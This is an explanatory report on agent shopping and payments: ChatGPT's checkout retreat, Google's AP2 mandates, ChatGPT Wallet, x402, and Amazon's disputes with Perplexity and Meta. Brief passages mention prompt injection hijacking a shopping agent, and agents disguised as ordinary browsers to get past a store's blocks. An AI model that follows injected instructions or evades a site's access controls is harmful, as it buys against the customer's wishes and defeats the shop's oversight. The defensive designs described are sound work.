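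People seem to have used ChatGPT to research products and then bought them elsewhere. In March 2026 Forrester surveyed adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used ChatGPT or similar services. Researching products was among their two most common uses, and completing a purchase was the least common. *OpenAI pulls back on ChatGPT checkout* also reports that a source told The Information that ChatGPT users weren't buying. But the British and Canadian respondents couldn't use Instant Checkout, and the Americans could use it at only a few shops, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if most shops offered it.

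Walmart provided a better test because it had so much to sell. Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that it would join, and from November it offered about 200,000 products, as Goodwin reports in *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, Walmart's head of product and design, told WIRED in March that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was a third as high inside ChatGPT as when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website. He called the experience "unsatisfying".

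The ratio may exaggerate the effect of the checkout. Neither Goodwin nor Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports how many shoppers were in each group or how Walmart counted them. Shoppers who click through to a shop have already shown some interest, so they may be more likely to buy wherever the checkout is. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped, here's what comes next* describes a comparison between products for sale in the chat and products that required a click, so the products may have differed too. Walmart was also about to launch its own replacement. Still, a threefold gap is large, and Walmart acted on it.

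OpenAI told Digital Commerce 360 in early March that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", meaning the apps that companies build to run inside ChatGPT. On 24 March, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed that merchants would use their own checkouts. It explained that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to ...".

### Why it failed

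OpenAI didn't explain what it meant by "flexibility", but Instant Checkout clearly lacked functions that online shoppers are used to. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* lists loyalty schemes and baskets with several items among the reported difficulties. Someone who wanted a kettle and a box of tea would have had to place two orders, and might have paid for delivery twice. Walmart's replacement supports this explanation, since it lets customers log in, use their loyalty benefits and keep one basket across Walmart's site and ChatGPT.

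The hard part was probably connecting each merchant's systems and keeping the data current. Forrester reports that chatbots showed products that were out of stock, and others that merchants had never meant to sell through them. The protocol's format doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Stripe's documentation includes an example order with two different products, although ChatGPT accepted only one. Digital Commerce 360 names tax as a complication, along with stock and changing prices, but the protocol has a field for tax and leaves the calculation to the merchant.

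Merchants also had reasons to keep the checkout. On 3 March, Shopify's president Harley Finkelstein told investors that a transaction involves far more than payment, including subscriptions, stock, delivery, taxes and how a shop presents its goods. He also stressed the value of the data Shopify gathers from billions of transactions. Under Instant Checkout, the kettle shop still got the order and the customer's address, but the customer no longer visited its website, where it could have shown the $62 model or sold the extended warranty. Forrester advised merchants to keep the checkout for its data and profits.

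Finkelstein's company makes its money from checkouts, and not every retailer agreed with him. On the day OpenAI confirmed the withdrawal, the clothing company Gap announced that it would sell directly inside Google's Gemini.

It is harder to show that shoppers wanted to see the shop's page before paying. Walmart's figures fit this explanation and the missing functions equally well, because shoppers who clicked through got both the familiar page and the full basket. Walmart's newer app could help separate the two explanations, because it restores the basket and the loyalty benefits but keeps the shopper in ChatGPT. If its conversion rate came close to the website's, the missing functions would look like the main cause.

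Slow onboarding explains why there were so few shops. Stripe's existing customers could supposedly enable these payments with one line of code, but merchants also needed OpenAI's approval and an accurate feed. In an early review, Search Engine Land complained about the limited selection and the amount of prompting a purchase took. But a shortage of shops can't explain Walmart's low conversion rate, since its shoppers were already looking at products they could buy. Of the four explanations, the missing functions have the most support because they match OpenAI's stated reason and are exactly what Walmart changed.

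### What stayed in ChatGPT

OpenAI kept the product feeds and extended the protocol to cover product search as well as purchases. By 24 March, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were supplying data this way. Shopify supplies the data for its merchants, who don't have to do anything. Someone who finds a product in ChatGPT can open the shop's website in a browser window inside the app and pay there, so they again see the shop's own page and everything the shop wants to put on it.

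Larger retailers can build their own apps within ChatGPT, which give them more control over what the customer sees than Instant Checkout did. Walmart's app runs on Sparky, its shopping assistant, and takes the customer from ChatGPT's suggestions into what Payments Dive calls a Walmart environment, which uses Walmart's own payment system. Sephora announced an app that includes its loyalty programme and planned to add a checkout later.

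The protocol has grown since the withdrawal. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a co-creator, and the protocol supports baskets. A shop can also let an agent act in a customer's account through OAuth, the login standard MCP uses, and send the agent updates on delivery and refunds. Stripe's competitor Adyen supports the protocol too. OpenAI returned to purchases in November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay on merchants' websites.

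### Google's version

Google is still trying to move the purchase into the chat. On 11 January 2026 it announced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping and checkout by agents, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. More than 20 other companies, including Stripe, endorsed it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces AI Mode Checkout Protocol, Business Agent*. The checkout appears in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search. Shoppers pay with Google Pay, using cards and addresses they have saved with Google, and the retailer remains the seller of record.

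By default, the purchase takes place in Google's own interface, which Google calls native checkout. Approved merchants with complicated checkouts can instead embed their own design in a frame. A kettle shop could use that frame to explain its delivery terms in its own words.

The same day, Walmart (2026) announced plans for a Gemini experience with the functions that Instant Checkout lacked. Customers who link their accounts can combine an order with items already in their Walmart basket and keep their membership benefits. The Decoder's *Google gives AI shopping agents cart, catalog, and loyalty features* reports that in March Google added baskets, current stock and prices, and loyalty accounts to the protocol. Google's Universal Cart lets shoppers either pay with Google Pay or transfer their items to the merchant's website, according to Mitchell's (2026) *Google expands commerce tools across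 Gemini & YouTube*.

Google has rolled out checkout in AI Mode gradually. The first US purchases, from Etsy and Wayfair, came in February, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026). Google launched the checkout in Canada on 4 November with lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, the department store Simons and some Shopify merchants, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (2026). Loyalty rewards were planned there but not yet available, eight months after Google had added them to the protocol. Google's help page has since added retailers in Australia and India, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* reports.

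Google, like OpenAI, admits only selected merchants for now. Shopify's Mani Fazeli said its merchants could sell to Canadians this way "with zero extra work", but the launch covered only some of them. From 2027, Google plans to let retailers turn on the checkout themselves through Merchant Center, where many already maintain product feeds. That could help Google avoid the onboarding problem that held back Instant Checkout. Google is adding countries and retailers, which is evidence of its commitment but doesn't show whether shoppers are any more willing to buy in Gemini than they were in ChatGPT.

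## Agent payments: how a person's consent to a purchase is recorded

With Instant Checkout, the person still saw the total and tapped "Buy". Online card payments assume that a human does this, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* explains. If the cardholder later disputes a charge, the bank mainly needs to know whether the cardholder or a thief made the purchase. When an agent does the buying, the cardholder may have asked for a purchase but got the wrong thing. According to eCommerceNews Australia, someone then has to establish what the customer told the software to do and whether the purchase matched those instructions.

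An ordinary card record would show that the kettle shop charged $54.52 to the right card, but not that the person had asked for a kettle under $50.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 supporting companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 uses *mandates*, which are signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The first version, 0.1, covered card payments with the person present and had an "intent mandate" for the request, a "cart mandate" for the final basket and a "payment mandate". Version 0.2 has only two kinds of mandate. A *Checkout Mandate* shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a *Payment Mandate* shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for it.

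AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds the kettle and fills the basket.
- The *merchant* sets the price and completes the order.
- The *credential provider* supplies the means of payment, such as a token for a saved card.
- The *merchant's payment processor* takes the payment.
- The *trusted surface* is the screen on which the person reviews and approves the mandates.

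One company can fill several or all of these roles. But the trusted surface must not use a language model, and every check must run in ordinary code that follows fixed rules. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A prompt injection could still make the agent propose the wrong kettle, but if the agent changed the order after the person had approved it, the order would fail the later checks.

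AP2 doesn't cover product searches or baskets, so it has to work inside a shopping protocol such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the shop's complete offer, including the shop's signature.

#### With the person present

AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase that the person approves on the spot. For the steel kettle, it would go like this:

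1. The agent fills the basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout for one kettle with express delivery, at $54.52.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The person reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
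5. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The processor and the shop then each issue a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a *hash*, a short code computed from the text of the shop's signed checkout. Changing a single character would produce a different hash, so if the shop added a warranty after step 3, it couldn't later claim that the person had approved it.

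According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page can often replace this procedure, because the person approves the final order anyway. The mandates are more useful when the person is no longer there to approve it.

#### With the person away

Suppose the steel kettle is out of stock on Tuesday evening, and the person wants the agent to buy one if more arrive in time. The person approves *open* mandates, which set limits instead of describing a finished order. When the agent has an order within those limits, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

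The payments company Eco lists allowed merchants and acceptable items among the limits in an open Checkout Mandate. The example below is invented and simplified. Only "vct", "cnf" and "exp" are AP2's own field names:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "limits": [
    {"type": "merchants", "allowed": ["Kettle Corner"]},
    {"type": "items", "allowed": ["K28", "K44"]},
    {"type": "deliver_by", "date": "2026-10-09"}
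  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(Wednesday at midnight)"
}
```

The "vct" field gives the mandate's type and version. The key in "cnf" ties the mandate to this agent, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the agent's private key. The "exp" field sets when the mandate expires, and AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task.

The spending limit goes into the open Payment Mandate, which the agent sends to the credential provider, so the shop needn't learn how much the person is willing to pay. In the A2A example, by contrast, the request sent to the shop's agent included the $50.

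On Wednesday the steel kettle is back in stock, and the agent puts together the same $54.52 order. If the person set a $50 limit on the whole charge, the credential provider must refuse it. The agent could then buy the plastic kettle, which would cost $37.24 with express delivery and tax at the same rate. Alternatively, the provider can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the person back to approve the steel kettle. With a $55 limit, the agent could have bought the steel kettle without asking again. The person therefore has to decide before leaving whether "under $50" includes delivery and tax.

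Developers can add new kinds of limit, but they have to specify exactly how ordinary code should evaluate them. That is easy for a price, a date or a stock code, but a request for "a quiet kettle" would have to be translated into a maximum noise level or a list of models.

An agent could also use the same open mandates at two shops and end up buying two kettles. AP2 forbids the agent to present them again unless it has received a rejection for the first attempt. This safeguard is weak by itself because it relies on the agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a possible attacker. The credential provider is better placed to catch a second attempt because it must see a Payment Mandate before it issues a token.

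#### What a dispute could check

Suppose the customer finds the $54.52 charge and says they never agreed to more than $50. An investigator can recompute the hash of the shop's checkout and compare it with the one in the mandates. The investigator can also check whether the receipts belong to those mandates and whether the order stayed within the limits. If the open Payment Mandate set a limit of $50, the credential provider should have refused the payment. If the limit was $55, the evidence contradicts the customer's claim.

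The documents may be spread across several companies. The credential provider may keep the Payment Mandate, which identifies the order by its hash but doesn't list the items. To see the kettle and its delivery date, an investigator needs the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent. Version 0.2 has no automatic way to request it, and leaves the rules on keeping records and settling disputes to others.

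The signature may also not prove that the person approved the purchase. AP2 lets either the person sign with their own credential or the company behind the agent sign with its key. Shops accept the company's signature because the company is on a list of trusted providers. But that signature proves only that the company reported the person's approval, so it can't settle a dispute over whether the company's app showed the person the wrong total.

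A mandate also doesn't include the conversation that led to it, and AP2 doesn't regulate how an agent turns a request into limits. If the agent left out the Friday deadline and the person approved the mandate without noticing, the records would support the shop even if the kettle came on Monday.

Standardisation of Google's AP2 protocol will continue in working groups of FIDO, an industry alliance known for its standards for logging in without passwords.

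### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet is available at first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States through *dots*, the company's personal agents. Subscribers must be at least 18 and have an eligible card from a US issuer.

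The person adds a card once. Before a dot buys the kettle, the person sees the shop, the item, the $54.52 total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Every purchase needs its own approval. The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. News' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) reports that each token is for one transaction. The shop charges the token, and neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card number.

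Because the token has the same parts as an ordinary card, it works in the checkouts that shops already have. Shops don't have to apply to OpenAI or adopt a new protocol, as they had to for Instant Checkout. OpenAI also takes no share of sales for now.

The shop may still block the agent by accident. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* notes that retailers that tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. OpenAI advises them to recognise agents by their Web Bot Auth signatures. Even if the agent reaches the checkout, fraud-detection software may decline a legitimate payment, so OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies and with the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* adds that a person who approves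 a payment still needs the shop's confirmation to know that the order went through.

The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. Under AP2, the shop would receive a signed version of such a record. An ordinary checkout form collects a card number, a security code and an expiry date, which don't show what the customer approved. If a customer disputed a purchase because the agent bought the wrong item, the shop would probably have to rely on OpenAI or the card network for evidence of the approval.

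OpenAI expects to drop the separate approvals eventually. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) lists spending limits, categories and time periods among the conditions users could set in advance. These resemble AP2's open mandates. A broad category such as "kitchen goods" would let the agent choose either the plastic kettle or the steel one, or buy a different product, such as a toaster. Visa has been similarly cautious, expecting people to approve most agent purchases themselves at first, according to a report carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal.

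OpenAI calls its product the first wallet that both lets agents pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Mastercard's programme for agents, Agent Pay, already hid the card number by using "agentic tokens", an extension of the network's existing substitute card numbers. The payments company PayOS and Mastercard announced on 29 September 2025 that an agent had used Mastercard's token system to make a purchase without exposing the card, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Standardize How to Build AI Agents* reports. Mastercard also wants agents to buy for businesses, and gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a launch campaign.

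### x402: paying for a single web request

Card payments are poorly suited to a one-cent purchase because the fees could exceed the price. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 for payments of this size. Its name comes from one of the status codes that web servers send to indicate the result of a request, such as 404 for "Not Found". Code 402 means "Payment Required" and dates from the 1990s, but websites had hardly used it before x402.

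The payments are in a *stablecoin*, a digital currency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Suppose the agent wants the text of a page of kettle reviews from a service that charges a cent:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the text.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currencies it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to transfer one cent to that address.
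4. The agent sends the request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the signature and has the transfer carried out on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Many servers leave this step to an outside service called a facilitator.
6. The server sends the text.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the exchange can take a few seconds. But the signature in step 3 proves only that someone with the wallet's key agreed to pay this amount to this address. If the agent has the key, the person's last decision may have been to put $20 into the wallet. The balance is then the only firm limit on what the agent can spend, unless the wallet software adds others. Nothing in the exchange records what the person wanted, and they can't dispute a stablecoin transfer the way they could dispute a card charge.

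These gaps matter less for the things people buy this way. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges $0.01 per query to extract text from websites. Other sellers offer browser sessions, generated images and contact data for sales teams. Few people would want to approve each of a hundred one-cent queries.

#### How much of the trade is real

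Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* reports over 200 million x402 transactions by June 2026, citing a tracker run by Major Matters. It also cites a finding by the data company Artemis that more than 95% of the activity was "protocol signaling" rather than trade between a buyer and a seller.

Much of the rest may be traders paying themselves. Artemis looks for wallets that act as both buyer and seller, and for *wash trading*, in which the seller's money flows back to the buyer to make a service look busy. Forkast reports that Artemis classes about half of transactions as artificial, while Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports an average artificial share of 63.94% between November 2025 and February 2026, with a peak of 90.21% on one day. Outsiders can't check Artemis's exact method, which it keeps secret so that traders can't evade it.

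The amounts of money are more useful than the transaction counts, because a million transactions could be worth a few dollars or a few million. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* compares three totals for 30 days. The Major Matters tracker provides a fourth estimate, which Forkast reports as a daily range and which the table multiplies by 30:

| Who measured | Volume in 30 days |
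|---|---|
| x402.org, the protocol's own site | $24 million |
| Allium, a data company | about $3 million |
| Artemis | under $2 million |
| Major Matters | $0.84 million to $1.2 million |

The filter for artificial trades doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Artemis classed about 81% of the volume as artificial, and removing that share from $24 million would still leave $4.6 million. The sites probably also differ in which payments they count as x402, or in the dates they cover.

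The low estimates come from separate data and are fairly close to each other, so real trade is most plausibly about $1 million to $3 million a month. That is tiny for a protocol with 200 million recorded transactions.

TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain data, found that much of the payment volume in late 2025 was consistent with people creating *meme tokens*, cryptocurrencies that people mostly buy as a joke or a gamble. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract (a blockchain program that receives and forwards funds) rather than to a broad range of sellers. Payments for AI services picked up again in mid-2026, this time through a shared payment router. A rise in the total could therefore reflect one busy program, even after analysts remove the wash trades.

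### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Payment tokens protect the customer's card, but they don't ensure that the agent buys what the customer chose. If an agent had picked a kettle in the wrong colour at the right price, Stripe's token for Instant Checkout would still have worked.

The law on stolen cards doesn't fit this case well either. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. The Act was written for human buyers, and courts may have to decide how it applies to software. Still, a customer who gave an agent access to a card and told it to buy a kettle would have trouble arguing that the agent lacked authority to buy one.

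Rights to return goods are more helpful because they don't depend on who made the mistake. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The shop has to refund the price and its cheapest standard delivery charge, but not the extra cost of faster delivery. The kettle shop's standard delivery is free, so it could keep the $7 the customer paid for express. It could also make the customer pay to send the kettle back. US federal law gives no such general right for online purchases, so an American customer would often depend on the shop's own returns policy.

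American Express has promised to cover some of the remaining losses. It announced *Agent Purchase Protection* on 14 April 2026, at a time when, according to Fortune (2026), purchases by agents had seen "relatively limited adoption". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as a future service and sets these conditions:

- The customer uses an eligible US credit card from American Express.
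- The agent is registered with the company and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the purchase intent that the customer approved.
- The purchase deviates from that intent, or the agent made another eligible error.
- The customer has first started a return with the shop, where that is possible.

American Express would then cover the full amount and other reasonable costs that the error caused. If the approved intent was a kettle for at most $50 and the agent bought the $62 model, the customer would have a good claim. The $54.52 order is harder to judge because the result depends on whether the recorded limit applied to the kettle or to the total.

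American Express may reject claims when the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It therefore might not cover an example in Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust*, in which an agent asked for a "quiet hotel room under $250" books one beside a busy street. The price is easy to check, but the customer and American Express could disagree about whether the room is "quiet". As with AP2's limits, the customer has the strongest case when the request contains only terms that a computer can check.

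ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use the American Express developer kit, so it meets one of the conditions. American Express was still writing the specification for registering agents when it published these terms, and it reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

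## Amazon and Walmart: who decides whether an agent may enter

An agent whose payment token works like an ordinary card, such as a token from ChatGPT Wallet, can in principle pay at any online shop, but the shop may refuse to let it in. Amazon blocks other companies' shopping agents, while Walmart has built an entrance for agents it approves. To enforce either policy, a shop has to tell agents from people, which is hard when both use the same pages.

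### How a shop recognises an agent

Every request from a browser includes a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser and the operating system. Chrome on Windows sends something like this:

```
Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36
(KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/150.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
```

Chrome's user-agent string also names Mozilla and Safari because browser makers used to copy their rivals' strings to get the same pages from websites. A program can send any string its developer likes, so an agent can call itself Chrome.

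Shops therefore look for other clues, such as clicks too fast for a human or an internet address that belongs to a data centre. These clues don't help much with an agent in the customer's own browser, which uses the customer's home connection and login. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI.

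Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself with a signature. Engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, drafted the method. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. An agent looking for the kettle would use it like this:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key on its own website.
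2. The agent signs each request to the kettle shop with the private key.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The shop decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or block it.

A simplified request for the steel kettle's page might look like this:

```
GET /kettles/k44 HTTP/1.1
Host: (the shop's domain)
Signature-Agent: "(the agent company's domain)"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
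  created=1791244800;expires=1791244860;
  keyid="(fingerprint of the public key)";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature itself):
```

The "@authority" entry means the signature covers the shop's domain, so nobody can reuse it at a different shop. The two timestamps, in seconds, make it expire after a minute.

A valid signature proves that someone with the agent company's private key recently signed a request to this shop. It doesn't identify the customer or prove that the customer agreed to pay $54.52. It also doesn't show that the agent is safe, since an agent hijacked by a prompt injection still signs its requests. A missing signature proves even less, because neither people nor agents posing as people sign their requests.

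Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature and adds a label for whether the agent is browsing or paying. Each signature also covers the page's address and includes a number that the agent may use only once, so a shop can reject a copied request. The agent can attach signed details that help the shop recognise a returning customer or take the payment. Visa vets the agents, so the shop doesn't have to assess every agent company itself. But the agent chooses its own label, so "paying" isn't evidence that the customer approved the price. For that, the shop would need something like the signed mandates in Google's AP2.

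### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on unwelcome agents concerns one that didn't identify itself. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon's ordinary pages. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, sets out how the appeals court understood the system. For the kettle, it would work like this:

1. The customer, logged in to Amazon in Comet, asks for a kettle under $50.
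2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on the steel kettle.
5. The Assistant clicks, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon receives every request from the customer's own computer and account.

Amazon says that it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, but that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised the Comet agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the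 agent. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025.

Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet off Amazon because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" there, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express.

#### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

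Customers had given Perplexity permission to use their accounts, but Amazon hadn't. A 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have shared their logins with it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win. The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reports that she also ordered Perplexity to delete the Amazon data it had collected.

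#### Who enters the site

Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the case could be seen as one in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

On 4 August the three judges vacated the injunction, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and the law applies to "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," they wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never contacted Amazon's. In Judge Tung's analogy, the customer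 keeps the key and opens the door while Perplexity gives directions.

This let the court distinguish the case from that of Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. Because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

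The judges weren't convinced that Amazon needed protection in the meantime either. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they found its evidence of harm weak and abstract because it amounted to claims that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. But they wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

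The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had argued for this outcome in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined. EFF and McCarthy welcomed the decision.

The reasoning depends more on which computer contacts Amazon than on who makes the decisions. Some agents run in a browser on their maker's servers. Such an agent could buy the same kettle with the same clicks, but the maker's servers would contact Amazon directly, and a court might decide that the maker had accessed the site. Ropes & Gray therefore advises developers to consider having the user's device contact the site instead.

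#### What the court left open

The judges limited their decision to "access" under the two anti-hacking laws and to the facts before them, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They said that an agent with more autonomy might lead to a different result. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the judges also didn't decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation. The decision concerned only the temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case.

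In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A company can use a contract to stop access that the CFAA doesn't prohibit, as LinkedIn did with hiQ Labs, which collected public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting them wasn't unauthorised access, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

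Amazon's customers face a difficulty because they are the ones who have agreed to its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where the decision leaves them if Perplexity isn't responsible. He warns that people could face legal trouble for everyday browsing if they had to confirm their permission to visit every site. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon when the company has said so clearly that it doesn't want these agents.

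#### After the appeal

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's servers contradicted something the company had told the judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

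Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

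The August decision assumed that the customer's browser made every request to Amazon. If Amazon can prove that the mobile version or Perplexity's employees reached its servers in another way, the court's reasoning might no longer protect Perplexity.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use".

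According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also said that Muse scraped account data and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It added that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block, but its launch announcement had said that Muse "has no visibility into people’s passwords or payment methods". Anything a user shares goes into secure storage, and the agent can use it without seeing it. This doesn't fully answer Amazon's complaint, because Meta could be storing passwords, as Amazon says, even if the language model never sees them.

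Amazon compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison partly fits because Meta offers shopping as a service and chose to include Amazon. It fits less well because the customer already has an Amazon account and uses Muse to operate it, much as they would use a browser.

Amazon's own conduct weakens its argument about consent. In April 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, an agent that buys products from other brands' websites for people using Amazon's app. In early 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Meta refused to let Amazon opt out of Muse, but neither company had asked for permission first.

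Amazon also has less to lose than most shops by turning agents away, because many people who consult an AI model evidently go to Amazon anyway. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that 59.7% of consumers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. Other retailers fall in between. QVC, a shopping channel, lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout.

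### Walmart's entrance for approved agents

Walmart announced a different policy on 21 October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*. It consists of a gateway for agents, profiles that customers control, and terms that agents must follow.

#### The gateway

The Walmart Agent Gateway is an MCP server that lets approved agents search for products and place orders at Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse among the assistants the gateway is meant for.

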